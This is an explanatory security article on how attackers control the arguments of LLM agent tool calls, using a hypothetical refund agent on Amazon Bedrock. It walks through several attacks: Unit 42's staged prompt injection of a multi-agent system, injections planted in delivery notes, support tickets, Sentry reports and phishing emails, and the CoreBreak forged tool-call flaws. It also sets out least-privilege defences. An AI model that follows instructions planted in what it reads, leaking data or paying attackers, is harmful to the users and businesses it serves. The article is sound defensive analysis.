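# Tool calls with attacker-supplied arguments in LLM agents: action groups, authority and least privilege

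## What happens when an agent calls a tool?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model decides which tools to call, and with what values, to carry out a task. A tool is a function or API operation, such as a database lookup, a payment or an outgoing email. The model produces only text, so it cannot run a tool itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments. Arguments are the values the tool needs, such as an order number, an amount or a recipient. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, reads the tool call and runs the tool.

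The security problem arises because the model that writes the arguments also reads customers' messages, web pages, documents and the results of earlier calls, and strangers wrote much of that text. Someone who can put text in front of the model may be able to influence how much money a refund tool pays out or where an email goes. The severity depends on factors outside the model: whose permissions the tool's code uses, what the code checks before it acts, and how far the developer has followed least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the permissions its task needs.

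Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service, is a convenient case to study because Amazon documents the mechanism field by field. Developers bundle the operations an agent may call into named sets called action groups. Each action group includes a schema, which is a machine-readable description of each operation and its parameters, and specifies how the operations are carried out. Listing an operation in an action group settles tool exposure, meaning which tools the agent can call at all. It does not settle call authorization, which is the separate decision about whether a particular call may run with its argument values and for the person involved.

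### One refund, from message to payment

A hypothetical shop has a support agent with three tools in one action group: `getOrder(orderId)`, `refundOrder(orderId, amount)` and `sendEmail(to, body)`. AWS gave managing retail orders as a typical job when it announced the service's general availability. A customer writes that the kettle from order 1182 arrived broken and asks for her money back.

The runtime first assembles a prompt. AWS's *Advanced prompt templates* prints the default layouts in full. They combine the developer's instructions, some standing guidelines, the customer's question and a scratchpad for the earlier steps of the turn. The model also receives descriptions of the available tools. For `refundOrder`, it gets a name, a sentence or two on when to use the tool, and a list of parameters, but not the code that issues the refund.

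The model then generates its output in the format required for the model the developer chose. The template for the Claude 3 models requires tagged text, with one tag for the tool's name and one for each parameter. The template for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 requires a JSON object with a function name and a dictionary of argument names and values. The Claude templates also include the guideline "Never assume any parameter values while invoking a function." This is sensible, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

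In the kettle case, the model needs the order record before it can refund anything, so it first calls `getOrder` with the value 1182. The runtime parses the tool and argument from the model's output and passes them to the tool's code, which queries the shop's database and returns the record: one kettle, 45 dollars, delivered on Tuesday. Amazon calls this result an observation. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*, the runtime adds the observation to the prompt and invokes the model again, and the loop continues until the agent has a reply for the user or has to ask for more information.

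On the second pass the model outputs a call to `refundOrder` with order 1182 and amount 45. The tool's code sends the refund request to the payment provider, and 45 dollars leave the shop's account. This transfer is the side effect, and the steps before it only produced text. The confirmation comes back as another observation, and on the third pass the model writes the customer a polite answer.

The customer never typed the number 45. It went from the database into the tool result, then into the prompt, and then into the model's output. This is normal and intended, because an agent that could only repeat values from the user's message would be close to useless. AWS's *Define OpenAPI schemas for your agent's action groups in Amazon Bedrock* gives a similar insurance example, in which one operation returns a list of open claims and the agent can use the claim numbers as inputs to the operations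 that find missing documents and send reminders.

Bedrock keeps the conversation history for the whole session and includes it in later prompts, so text from an earlier turn can still affect the arguments the model generates for a tool call.

### How a developer defines an action group

There are two ways to define the operations an agent can call. The more explicit one is an OpenAPI schema, a standard format for describing web APIs. For each operation, the developer gives a path, an HTTP method, a description, an identifier, the parameters and the expected responses. The model relies on the description to pick the operation.

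The simpler way to define an action group is with function details, which consist of a function name and a list of parameters, each with a data type and a flag for whether the function requires it. AWS's *Define function details for your agent's action groups in Amazon Bedrock* uses a hotel booking as its example. The function requires a hotel name, a check-in date, an email address and a yes or no on marketing emails, while the number of nights is optional. If the user asks to book Hotel X for tomorrow, the agent fills in the hotel name and check-in date and asks for the rest. According to AWS's *ParameterDetail*, the permitted types are string, number, integer, boolean and array, and a parameter's description can be up to 500 characters long.

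In these definitions, Bedrock does not support OpenAPI's `enum` field, which restricts a parameter to a fixed set of values. AWS advises developers to list the allowed values in the parameter's description instead. A shop that wants to limit refund reasons to "damaged", "late" and "wrong item" can do this, but it still has to check the value in its own code, because the model reads the description only as advice.

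The developer also decides how an action is carried out. The usual choice is a Lambda function, a piece of code that Amazon's cloud runs on demand. With the alternative, return of control, Bedrock passes the chosen operation and its parameters back to the developer's application, which runs the operation and sends the result in its next request. Either way, the model generates the argument values. Developers can separately require the user to confirm an action before it runs. AWS's *Handle fulfillment of the action* (2026) presents this option, which is off by default, as a safeguard against malicious prompt injections.

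### What the Lambda function receives

One action group can hold up to 11 API operations but only one Lambda function, as AWS's *Configure Lambda functions to send information that an Amazon Bedrock agent elicits* explains. In the shop, a single function therefore serves `getOrder`, `refundOrder` and `sendEmail`, and the code branches on the name of the operation. (All three then also run under one execution role, the cloud identity whose permissions a tool's code uses when it runs.) Bedrock passes each call to the function as an input event. For the kettle refund, with the group defined by function details, the event looks like this:

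```json
{
  "messageVersion": "1.0",
  "agent": {
    "name": "shop-support",
    "id": "EXAMPLE01",
    "alias": "live",
    "version": "3"
  },
  "inputText": "The kettle from order 1182 arrived broken. Can I get my money back?",
  "sessionId": "session-7041",
  "actionGroup": "OrderSupport",
  "function": "refundOrder",
  "parameters": [
    { "name": "orderId", "type": "string", "value": "1182" },
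    { "name": "amount", "type": "number", "value": "45" }
  ],
  "sessionAttributes": { "customerId": "C-309" },
  "promptSessionAttributes": {}
}
```

If the shop had used an OpenAPI schema, the event would have `apiPath` and `httpMethod` instead of `function`. For an operation that sends data, it would also have a `requestBody` with the same name, type and value triples. In both formats every value arrives as a string. The amount above is the text "45" labeled "number", and the function's author has to convert it.

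The fields sit side by side in one tidy object, which makes it easy to miss that they come from quite different places.

| Field | Content in the refund | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| `inputText` | the customer's message for this turn | the user |
| `actionGroup`, `function` | `OrderSupport`, `refundOrder` | the model, choosing among what the developer defined |
| `parameters`: names and types | `orderId` string, `amount` number | the developer's definition |
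| `parameters`: values | 1182 and 45 | the model |
| `sessionAttributes` | the customer's ID | the application, or the Lambda function in an earlier response |
| `promptSessionAttributes` | empty here | the application or the Lambda function, with a slot in the model's prompt |

The most important row is the one for parameter values. Amazon's wording about them is a little misleading. AWS describes the parameters as "determined from the user prompt", and other pages mention information the agent "elicits" from the user, as though the user had entered the values on a form. The logging documentation is more exact. Developers can turn on a trace of each step, which *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* says contains the prompt sent to the model, the model's raw response, the invocation built from that response, and the observation. The function in the invocation is the one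 "that the agent predicts should be called". The parameter values are also predictions, which the model generates after reading everything in its prompt.

A declared type lets the Lambda function check the form of an argument's value, but not who chose it. If an amount is declared as a number, the code can reject the word "everything", but 45 and 4,500 both pass. If an email address is declared as a string, the customer's address and a thief's both pass. The event also has no field for provenance, the record of which source an argument's value came from.

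The function can't reliably validate arguments by accepting only values that appear in the customer's message, `inputText`. In the kettle case, that check would block a legitimate refund, because the 45 came from the database. It would also pass a dishonest customer who typed the amount she wanted. The `sessionAttributes` field is more promising, since an application can put the signed-in customer's identity there without routing it through the model, but the function's author has to write code that uses it. The minimal example handlers that AWS publishes are skeletons that unpack the event and return a sample response, leaving any checks for the author to add.

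After running the operation, the function returns a response, which becomes the next observation. With function details, the function can also set a response state. `FAILURE` raises an exception for the session. `REPROMPT` is for invalid input and passes a string back to the model so that it can try again. If the shop's code rejects an amount this way, the model receives the rejection as text and may produce another call.

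### Function calling, MCP and the end of Agents Classic

Most of this mechanism is not specific to Amazon, and model developers generally call it function calling. The application sends descriptions of its functions with the prompt, the model returns a function name and arguments, and the application runs the function. By default, Bedrock relies on this ability where the model has it. AWS's *Customize agent orchestration strategy* says the default loop uses the model's own tool-use patterns where applicable. It calls the loop ReAct, for reason and action, because the model writes out its reasoning before each step.

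The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the next step, the connection between the application and the tool. Jones (2026) writes in *MCP Is Growing Up* that it began as "a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data, and services". An MCP server offers a set of tools, and any compatible application can call them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Anthropic's products depend on MCP, and downloads measure use only loosely, but the protocol is clearly widespread.

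An MCP tool call resembles the Lambda event. In the example request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 specification, the method is `tools/call`, the tool's name is `search`, and the only argument is a query for otters. Attached metadata identifies the client application and its version. This request also has no record of where the word "otters" came from. The new specification drops the protocol-level session, and the project suggests that a server that needs to remember something between calls should issue a handle and have the model pass it back as an argument. This is reasonable engineering, but the handle then passes through the model like any other argument, so a server would be unwise to treat possession of one as proof of the caller's identity.

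Amazon is also steering its customers toward MCP. Bedrock Agents, which launched in November 2023, is now called Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, and Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Accounts that used the service in the preceding 12 months can keep using it and create new agents, and Amazon has not planned an end-of-life date. But Amazon has stopped adding features and frozen the list of available models. Agents that stay on Classic will therefore miss whatever resistance to manipulation newer models acquire, so the older design's weaknesses will remain of some practical interest for years.

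The successor is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where a former action group becomes a set of MCP tools behind a component called the gateway. Each tool can wrap a web API or an existing Lambda function, and developers can also write tools directly as functions in the agent's code. AWS's *Mass-migrating AI agents to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how one Amazon team used AI coding agents to convert 20 healthcare and life-science agents in about two and a half hours, replacing monolithic Lambda handlers with 194 separate tool functions. AgentCore adds a policy engine that can check calls at the gateway. Amazon has since released a preview of Greenlight, a companion service that drafts and verifies such policies, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Developers can use the gateway to check a tool's arguments, but the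 model still writes them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. At the shop, a customer might write a message meant to make the model refund more than she paid. In indirect prompt injection, the agent reads the text in a document, web page or tool result, and the person talking to the agent may be innocent. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated indirect injection on a travel assistant it had built with Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read external websites. In a simpler example relayed by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the reader to approve it, and the recruiting system follows the line instead of only assessing it.

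When a customer attacks directly, the event passed to the Lambda function includes her text in `inputText`, provided she sent it in the current turn. When the attack text comes from a web page or an order record, `inputText` holds an innocent customer's ordinary question, and the only trace of the attack in the event is the argument value.

This problem resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field and a carelessly built query runs them. The well-understood fix is to send the query and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. One might hope to protect agents the same way, with instructions in one channel and data in another.

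The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that this hope is misplaced. David C., the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote the argument, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses it to compute a probability for each possible next token. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes his explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between data and instructions.

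In the refund example, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's complaint and the record from `getOrder` all end up in one sequence of tokens. The model generates the refund amount token by token, and each token's probability depends on the whole sequence before it. Templates mark the parts with tags and labels for the system, user and assistant, but these marks are also tokens. A model can learn to give them great weight, but nothing in the computation guarantees that it will do so when someone has designed a text to defeat them. By contrast, a database that receives a query properly separated from its data is built to guarantee that the data won't be treated as part of the query.

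A model does not obey every sentence it reads. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists several approaches under active research that can make an attack less likely to work, including detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking for the model which text is data. The centre objects that these all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two", so it doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

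The NCSC instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The shop's agent can issue refunds and the customer cannot, so an attacker can get a refund by getting the right number into `amount`, without breaking into the payment system.

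## How can an attacker choose the arguments?

An attacker can get a chosen value into a tool call by three routes, and each has a different entry requirement.

- A permitted user persuades the agent. This requires only access to the chat.
- A stranger writes text that the agent later reads. The stranger needs a way to put words into a document, ticket or database record that the agent will open, but may have no account with the service at all.
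- Someone hands the runtime a ready-made tool call, and the runtime runs it although no model decided on it. This requires a way to send structured data to the runtime or to alter the conversation history it keeps, and a runtime that doesn't check where a call came from.

A defence against one route may not protect against another. A shop that scans only its customers' messages for suspicious instructions will miss one hidden in an order record. Similarly, a model's resistance to manipulation doesn't help if an attack bypasses the model entirely.

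### A permitted user persuades the agent

Customers are supposed to choose some of the arguments. In the kettle example, the customer types her order number and the model copies it into `getOrder`. The refund amount is supposed to come from the order record, but the Lambda function can't check where the model got it, so a dishonest customer can choose the amount by getting the model to take it from her message.

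The attacker may not need a prompt injection. If she types a neighbour's order number, or claims that an intact kettle arrived broken, the model can fill in the arguments as the developer intended and the shop still loses money.

An attacker needs injection when the agent's instructions conflict with what the attacker wants. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes such a case on Bedrock. The researchers used a public AWS workshop sample, an energy-management application in which a supervisor agent divides the user's request among three collaborators that handle consumption forecasts, solar panels and peak load. All four agents used Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model and the default prompt templates. The researchers acted as a legitimate user of the chat interface. They did not enable guardrails (Bedrock's content filters) or the pre-processing step that checks and classifies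 a request before the agent works on it.

The tools belonged to the collaborators, so the attack text had to get past the supervisor first. The researchers did this in four stages.

1. They worked out the operating mode. A Bedrock application can send every request to the supervisor, or it can put a router in front that passes simple requests straight to a collaborator. The router and the supervisor have different prompt templates, so the researchers wrote a message that would produce one reply from a router and a different one from a supervisor.
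2. They identified the collaborators. The supervisor's template tells the model not to disclose its tools or the other agents' names. The researchers asked for a general description of the collaborators' abilities instead, and the answer was enough to infer what each one did.
3. They delivered their instructions to a chosen collaborator. In supervisor mode, they told the supervisor to forward the text unaltered, using the tool with which the agents message each other. In routing mode, they phrased the request so that it plainly fell within the collaborator's field.
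4. They exploited the collaborator. The solar panel agent paraphrased its own instructions for them. The peak load agent described its tools, including the inputs each one required and the outputs it returned. Finally, the solar panel agent called a tool with inputs that the researchers had written.

The tool in that last step opens support tickets, and the agent is supposed to use it only for solar panel problems that it can't resolve automatically. The researchers got it to open a ticket that reported a hardware failure and asked for a five-figure refund and some free credits. The tool's log showed that the call contained their exact text.

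The ticket requested a refund and credits, but the study doesn't show that either was paid, so Unit 42 overstates the result when it says the ticket "issues a refund and credits to the attacker". A clerk who checks the billing records would probably reject the ticket, while a program that automatically pays every request would complete the fraud. Still, the attacker fully controlled the arguments, and that control would carry over to a more dangerous tool.

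Amazon Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks blocked all of these attacks once the researchers enabled it. Amazon's security team and the researchers confirmed that the pre-processing stage also works against them when a developer configures it properly. The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI applications and advertises it in the study, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. Its finding that a built-in Amazon feature was enough is therefore somewhat more believable. But the finding covers only the texts that the researchers tried, and an attacker who knows about a filter can try different ones.

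The study demonstrates attacks on one model and gives no attack success rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a customer would succeed. It does show that the attacker needs little inside knowledge. The researchers wrote each new message using what the agents had already revealed about their own roles and tools. A shop should assume that a determined customer can find out that `refundOrder` exists and takes an `amount`.

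### A stranger writes text that the agent reads

Suppose the shop's order records include a delivery note for the driver, which anyone with the parcel's tracking link can write. An attacker finds the link on a discarded label and writes a note meant for the support agent instead. The attacker has no login for the customer's account and never opens the chat.

A few days later the customer asks for her money back. The model calls `getOrder` as before, but the record now includes the note. The model may well ignore the attacker's instructions. If it follows them, it could make a call like either of the altered ones below.

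| | Tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The call the customer wanted | `refundOrder` | order 1182, amount 45 |
| The attacker changes the tool | `sendEmail` | the attacker's address, and a body with the customer's name, street and order |
| The attacker changes one value | `refundOrder` | order 2290, amount 45 |

The attacker placed order 2290 earlier, and the payment provider sends refunds to the card that paid for the order. The customer's complaint therefore leads to a 45-dollar refund to the attacker.

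When the attacker changes which tool the agent calls, the call no longer fits the conversation. The customer asked for a refund and the agent emailed a stranger, a mismatch that a monitoring program or a person reading the log could notice. The shop might also decide that its support agent doesn't need to send email and remove `sendEmail` from the action group, which would end this version of the attack.

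Removing a tool won't help when the attacker changes only a value. The customer did want a refund, so the agent needs `refundOrder`. The order number has the right type and belongs to a real order, and the amount is correct. If the shop asks the customer to confirm "a refund of 45 dollars", she will say yes. To catch the substitution, the shop's code has to check that the order in the call belongs to the signed-in customer. If the attacker instead leaves the order number alone and raises the amount, the call passes that check, so the code also has to compare the amount with the price of the kettle.

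This distinction between tools and values matters less when a single argument can do almost anything. TNW's *Agentjacking* describes an attack on coding agents that read error reports from Sentry, a service that records crashes in running software. Anyone can post a report to the relevant address without a password. The attacker posts a fake report containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's advice for fixing the error. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent runs the command. The attacker doesn't have to make the agent pick an unusual tool, because coding agents routinely run commands. A terminal tool takes a whole command as its argument, so whoever writes the argument decides what the computer does.

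Support systems are an easy target because they are built to accept text from strangers. mbgsec, a security researcher's blog, describes an attack on Einstein, the AI assistant of the sales software company Salesforce. Many companies have web forms that automatically turn messages into Salesforce cases, and the researcher's team found hundreds of these forms with Google searches. An attacker uses one to plant a case. When a sales representative later asks Einstein about relevant cases, the text in the planted case takes over the representative's session.

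The same blog describes an attack that passes through one more system. The attacker submits a support ticket, which an automation copies into Jira, the company's internal task tracker. A developer who doesn't realize where the ticket came from points the coding agent Cursor at it, and Cursor collects the developer's secret keys and sends them out. The developer might have been wary of a customer's message, but a ticket in the company's own tracker looks like work assigned by a colleague. An agent that trusts internal sources more than external ones would make the same mistake.

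The planted text can also look like ordinary phishing rather than a technical attack. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis built an email agent, gave it a Gmail inbox containing fake credentials and customer data, and tested it with four simulated phishing attacks. The agent leaked mock AWS keys and customer records. A filter trained to spot phrases such as "ignore your instructions" may miss an email whose sender poses as a colleague in a hurry.

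These are demonstrations by people who set out to make the attack work, and they don't measure how often it fails. Unlike a permitted user, a stranger usually can't see the agent's replies and has to guess which tools it has. To get around this, an attacker could combine the two routes by signing up as a customer, learning about the tools as Unit 42 did, and then planting text in a record that the agent will open for somebody else.

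### A forged tool call reaches the runtime

A permitted user and a stranger both have to work through the model, which can refuse. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the co-founders of Stealth, presented a set of flaws that let attackers run tools without giving the model a chance to refuse. They called the pattern CoreBreak, as reported in The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). The affected runtimes accepted requests to run a tool without verifying that the model had generated them. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so the system prompt, the content filters and the model's training had no effect.

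CoreBreak covers four entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacks start from very different positions, and not all of them are open to anyone on the internet.

| Product | CVE and severity (of 10) | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830, 8.6 | a login with permission to send requests to the harness | AWS changed its servers by 31 July 2026 |
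| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | CVE-2026-18236, 9.3 | a way to insert or alter events in the session history | version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel AI SDK harness for Codex | CVE-2026-64650, 6.3 | code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox during a session with host tools | version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel AI SDK harness for OpenCode | CVE-2026-64651, 6.3 | the same | version 1.0.28 |

The Amazon flaw was in the successor to Bedrock Agents Classic, the service with action groups. None of the four entries concerns Classic itself. No public evidence shows that anyone used the flaws in a real attack, according to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a technical write-up drafted with AI models and reviewed by a person.

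#### Amazon's harness

The AgentCore harness is a managed service that runs the agent loop for developers. An application sends it a list of messages through the InvokeHarness operation. Each message can contain text and tool-use blocks, which hold tool calls. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that when the most recent message contained a tool-use block, the loop could run the named tool directly. The harness checked that the caller had signed in, but not that the tool call came from the model. The caller could therefore choose the tool and all its arguments.

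AWS now rejects tool-use blocks in the final message before they reach the loop, with no action needed from customers. The bulletin says the potential impact was limited to the tools configured on a given harness. This is a good argument for giving agents few tools, but it did not restrict the arguments a caller could supply. If the shop's harness had `refundOrder`, a caller could have named any order and any amount that the tool's code would accept. The limit is weaker still for a harness with a shell tool, which runs system commands. AWS's example of a request that the harness now rejects is a forged call to the built-in shell.

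Amazon has also taken responsibility for some input validation that it previously left to customers. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* said that the harness "does not add a security layer between the caller and the microVM", the small virtual machine in which a session runs. Customers were responsible for validating the input to InvokeHarness. AWS's *Security and access controls* now lists Amazon as responsible for checking the structure of these requests, while customers remain responsible for their content.

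Two other parts of the request still need the customer's attention. A caller who can set the model configuration can send the agent's prompts to a different model or provider. This could defeat the purpose of the new check, because an attacker who ran the replacement model's server could write the tool calls, and they would reach the loop as ordinary model output. A caller who can set the `skills` field can make the harness fetch instructions and scripts from a source the caller chooses, and the harness treats these as trusted. AWS advises removing such fields or restricting their values in applications that serve untrusted users.

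#### The Strands SDK

The harness runs on Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source agent framework, according to Techzine's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents*. Developers can also use Strands directly, and Amazon's fix to its managed service doesn't cover them. In the Python version, if the latest message contains a tool call, the event loop skips the model and runs the tool. The Strands release notes list this as a new feature. trackr.live describes it as a way to resume interrupted work, which is harmless as long as only the framework can write the messages.

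Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* documents that the framework treats message history as trusted input, an assumption developers have to respect. If an outsider supplies a tool-call block, "the block's author chooses the tool and its arguments outright."

A developer can easily break this assumption by accident. Suppose the shop's web page keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends all of it to the server with each new message. This design is simple, and the shop doesn't have to store chats. But the customer controls her browser, so she can add a message to the history that contains a complete call to `refundOrder`. If the server passes the history to Strands unchanged, the refund goes out without any model having processed the call.

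Strands does not appear to have been patched. In April 2026, a contributor proposed removing the shortcut and warned that outsiders could use it to reach the tools, but the maintainers closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. The Hacker News confirmed that the code was still in the project's main branch on 5 August, and trackr.live found neither a separate CVE entry nor a patched release. Strands Agents' *Changelog* lists releases across the project's products up to 23 November 2026, so developers would need to check the event loop in their installed version to know whether the shortcut is still there.

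In the meantime, the project tells developers to build the message history from their own records. If they must accept history from a caller, they should keep stripping tool-call blocks from the end of it until the last message contains none. The event loop checks only the last message, so deleting one forged call can expose another just before it. Developers who deploy their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime without the harness also have to do this filtering, because AWS provides no server-side protection there.

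Stripping tool calls from the history still leaves forged tool results. A customer who can edit the history could insert a fake `getOrder` result that lists the kettle at 4,500 dollars. This wouldn't make the runtime run anything, but the model would read the false price and might request a matching refund. The attacker would then control the refund amount by giving the model false data instead of instructions.

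#### Google's approval step

The flaw in Google's ADK was in the mechanism for approving sensitive calls. A developer can make the agent wait for someone to confirm a call before it uses a certain tool. The confirmation comes back as an event in the session history, and the framework then runs the tool.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the framework accepted this event without checking whether the tool belonged to the running agent, whether the tool required confirmation, or whether the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original call. An attacker who could write to the session history could therefore approve a call that the model had never made. The attacker could also wait for a genuine request to refund 45 dollars and supply a confirmation for 4,500, which the record would show as approved even though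 nobody had approved that amount.

trackr.live describes another way in. When developers used the mode that lets an agent stop and resume later, ADK accepted tool calls inside events that the user had written. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists version 2.5.0 as the release that fixes the forged confirmations, and the fix for the resumable mode came in the same version.

Google's flaw has the highest severity score of the four, partly because the score is based on an attacker who needs no privileges. How realistic that is depends on the application. If only the shop's server can write to the session history, an outsider must first break into the server or find some other way to change what it stores.

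#### Vercel's tool relay

Vercel's packages connect an application to Codex or OpenCode, two coding agents. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code without access to the rest of the computer. Some tools stay on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and a relay carries the agent's requests to them. The relay has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs in the sandbox.

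Vercel had built in a fallback method for this, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*. The relay looked at the command line that had started the requesting program and accepted the request if it contained the path of an approved helper script. But any program can have that path somewhere in its command line. A malicious software package that the agent had installed could therefore call the host's tools with arguments of its own, for example to look up secrets or deploy software. (NVD gives the name of the OpenCode package in this entry by mistake. The flaw it describes is in the Codex package, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the matching one in OpenCode.)

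The attacker already has code running in the sandbox. The sandbox exists so that untrusted code can run there without doing much harm, but the relay let the attacker's code use the host's tools from inside the sandbox.

Vercel removed the fallback. The relay now accepts a request only if it has a one-time authorization that expires quickly and matches the exact tool name and input that the software observed in the model's output. A program in the sandbox therefore can't change an argument on the way. This repair is more thorough than Amazon's, which blocks one way of submitting a forged call.

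Even this only proves that the call came from the model. If the delivery note leads the shop's model to refund order 2290, the request to the tool matches the model's output, so the relay would let the refund through. AWS therefore recommends an authorization check outside the model that runs before the tool does, "regardless of how the agent arrived at the call". In the shop, code that rejects refunds for other customers' orders would stop the refund for order 2290 whether it came from a persuasive customer, a planted note or a forged message.

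## Whose authority does a tool call carry?

The shop's agent can refund order 2290 for an attacker who has no right to the money. This kind of problem is much older than language models, and Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

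1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its programmers made the compiler write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.
3. The company kept its billing information in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
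4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the license and allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. The user gave it his authority by running it, and the license gave it authority over SYSX. It should have used the license only for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each.

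Checking the file name would have been a poor fix. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, BILL wasn't the only sensitive file in SYSX, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new file appeared there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became unsafe when somebody added the license.

Tymshare's programmers added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for a request. If the compiler had asked to open BILL on the user's authority, the operating system would have refused. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also proves the holder's right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. He couldn't give it a capability for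 BILL because he wouldn't have one.

The shop's refund request has the same weakness as the compiler's request to open a file. It contains an order number and an amount, but nothing that ties them to a person with a right to the money. The agent's case is also harder because an agent's argument may come from a stranger's delivery note while an innocent customer is in the chat, whereas Tymshare's user typed the file name himself.

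Least privilege is a slightly older idea than Hardy's story. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the definition that people still use. Every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

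The compiler's license broke this rule because it let the compiler write every file in SYSX, when the compiler needed to write only one. A license for STAT alone would have protected the billing records. But a user could then have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics, so the compiler would still have been a confused deputy, though it could have done less damage.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object. They add that this depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Bedrock and the services around it check permissions at several points during a refund, but the difficulty is whom they identify as the source.

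### Five permission checks on one refund

Suppose customer C-309 signs in on the shop's website, and its server passes her message to the agent. The orders are in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, and an outside payment provider handles the refunds. Amazon's permission system, IAM, controls most of what happens next. An IAM policy lists who may perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions.

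To call the agent, the shop's server sends the customer's message with an operation called InvokeAgent. IAM checks that the server's cloud identity has the `bedrock:InvokeAgent` permission. This permission applies to an agent alias, a label for a deployed version of the agent, as the sample policies in AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents* show. The customer has an account with the shop but not with AWS, so IAM checks the server's identity, and the result is the same for every customer. The model hasn't run yet, so there are no tool-call arguments to check.

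Bedrock runs the agent under an IAM role that the shop provides, called the **agent's service role**. The role's trust policy allows Bedrock to use it. Its permissions let Bedrock run the chosen model, fetch the action group's schema from storage and search any attached knowledge bases. The developer can add permissions for optional features such as guardrails. None of these permissions concerns refunds, so the shop could cut the role to the minimum the agent needs without changing what `refundOrder` can do.

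Grzelak found in *Bedrock'n'role* that the trust policies AWS's Bedrock console creates for roles like this one let any agent in the account use the role, instead of only the agent it was made for. An outsider can't easily exploit this, because someone still has to configure an agent to use the wrong role, and Grzelak says it "isn't a huge deal". It's worth fixing, but the fix only controls which agent can use the role.

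A **resource policy** is attached to the resource being used, in this case the Lambda function. The policy AWS documents has five parts that matter here, shown below with the shop's details filled in.

| Part of the policy | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Who may act | the Bedrock service |
| Permitted action | `lambda:InvokeFunction`, which runs a function |
| Which function | `shop-tools` |
| Condition `aws:SourceAccount` | the request comes from the shop's own AWS account |
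| Condition `aws:SourceArn` | the request comes from agent EXAMPLE01 |

The last condition identifies the agent by its ARN, Amazon's unique name for a resource. The policy has no condition on the customer or the argument values. It also doesn't distinguish between operations, because `getOrder` and `refundOrder` are both `lambda:InvokeFunction` at this point. The operation's name is inside the event that Bedrock sends to the function.

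When the code looks up the kettle, IAM checks whether the function's **execution role** may read the orders table. If the role's policy allows reading the whole table, the code can read every customer's orders, including 1182 and 2290. The code also needs permission to fetch the key for the payment provider from the shop's secret store.

**The payment provider's key.** The provider checks that the key belongs to the shop and permits refunds. It also receives the amount and a reference to the original payment, so it can apply its own rules, such as refusing to refund more than the buyer paid. But it doesn't know that C-309 is in a chat with the shop's agent, so the request looks like the shop's own decision to refund a payment.

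| Check | Whose identity it covers | What a pass allows | Does it use the argument values? |
|---|---|---|---|
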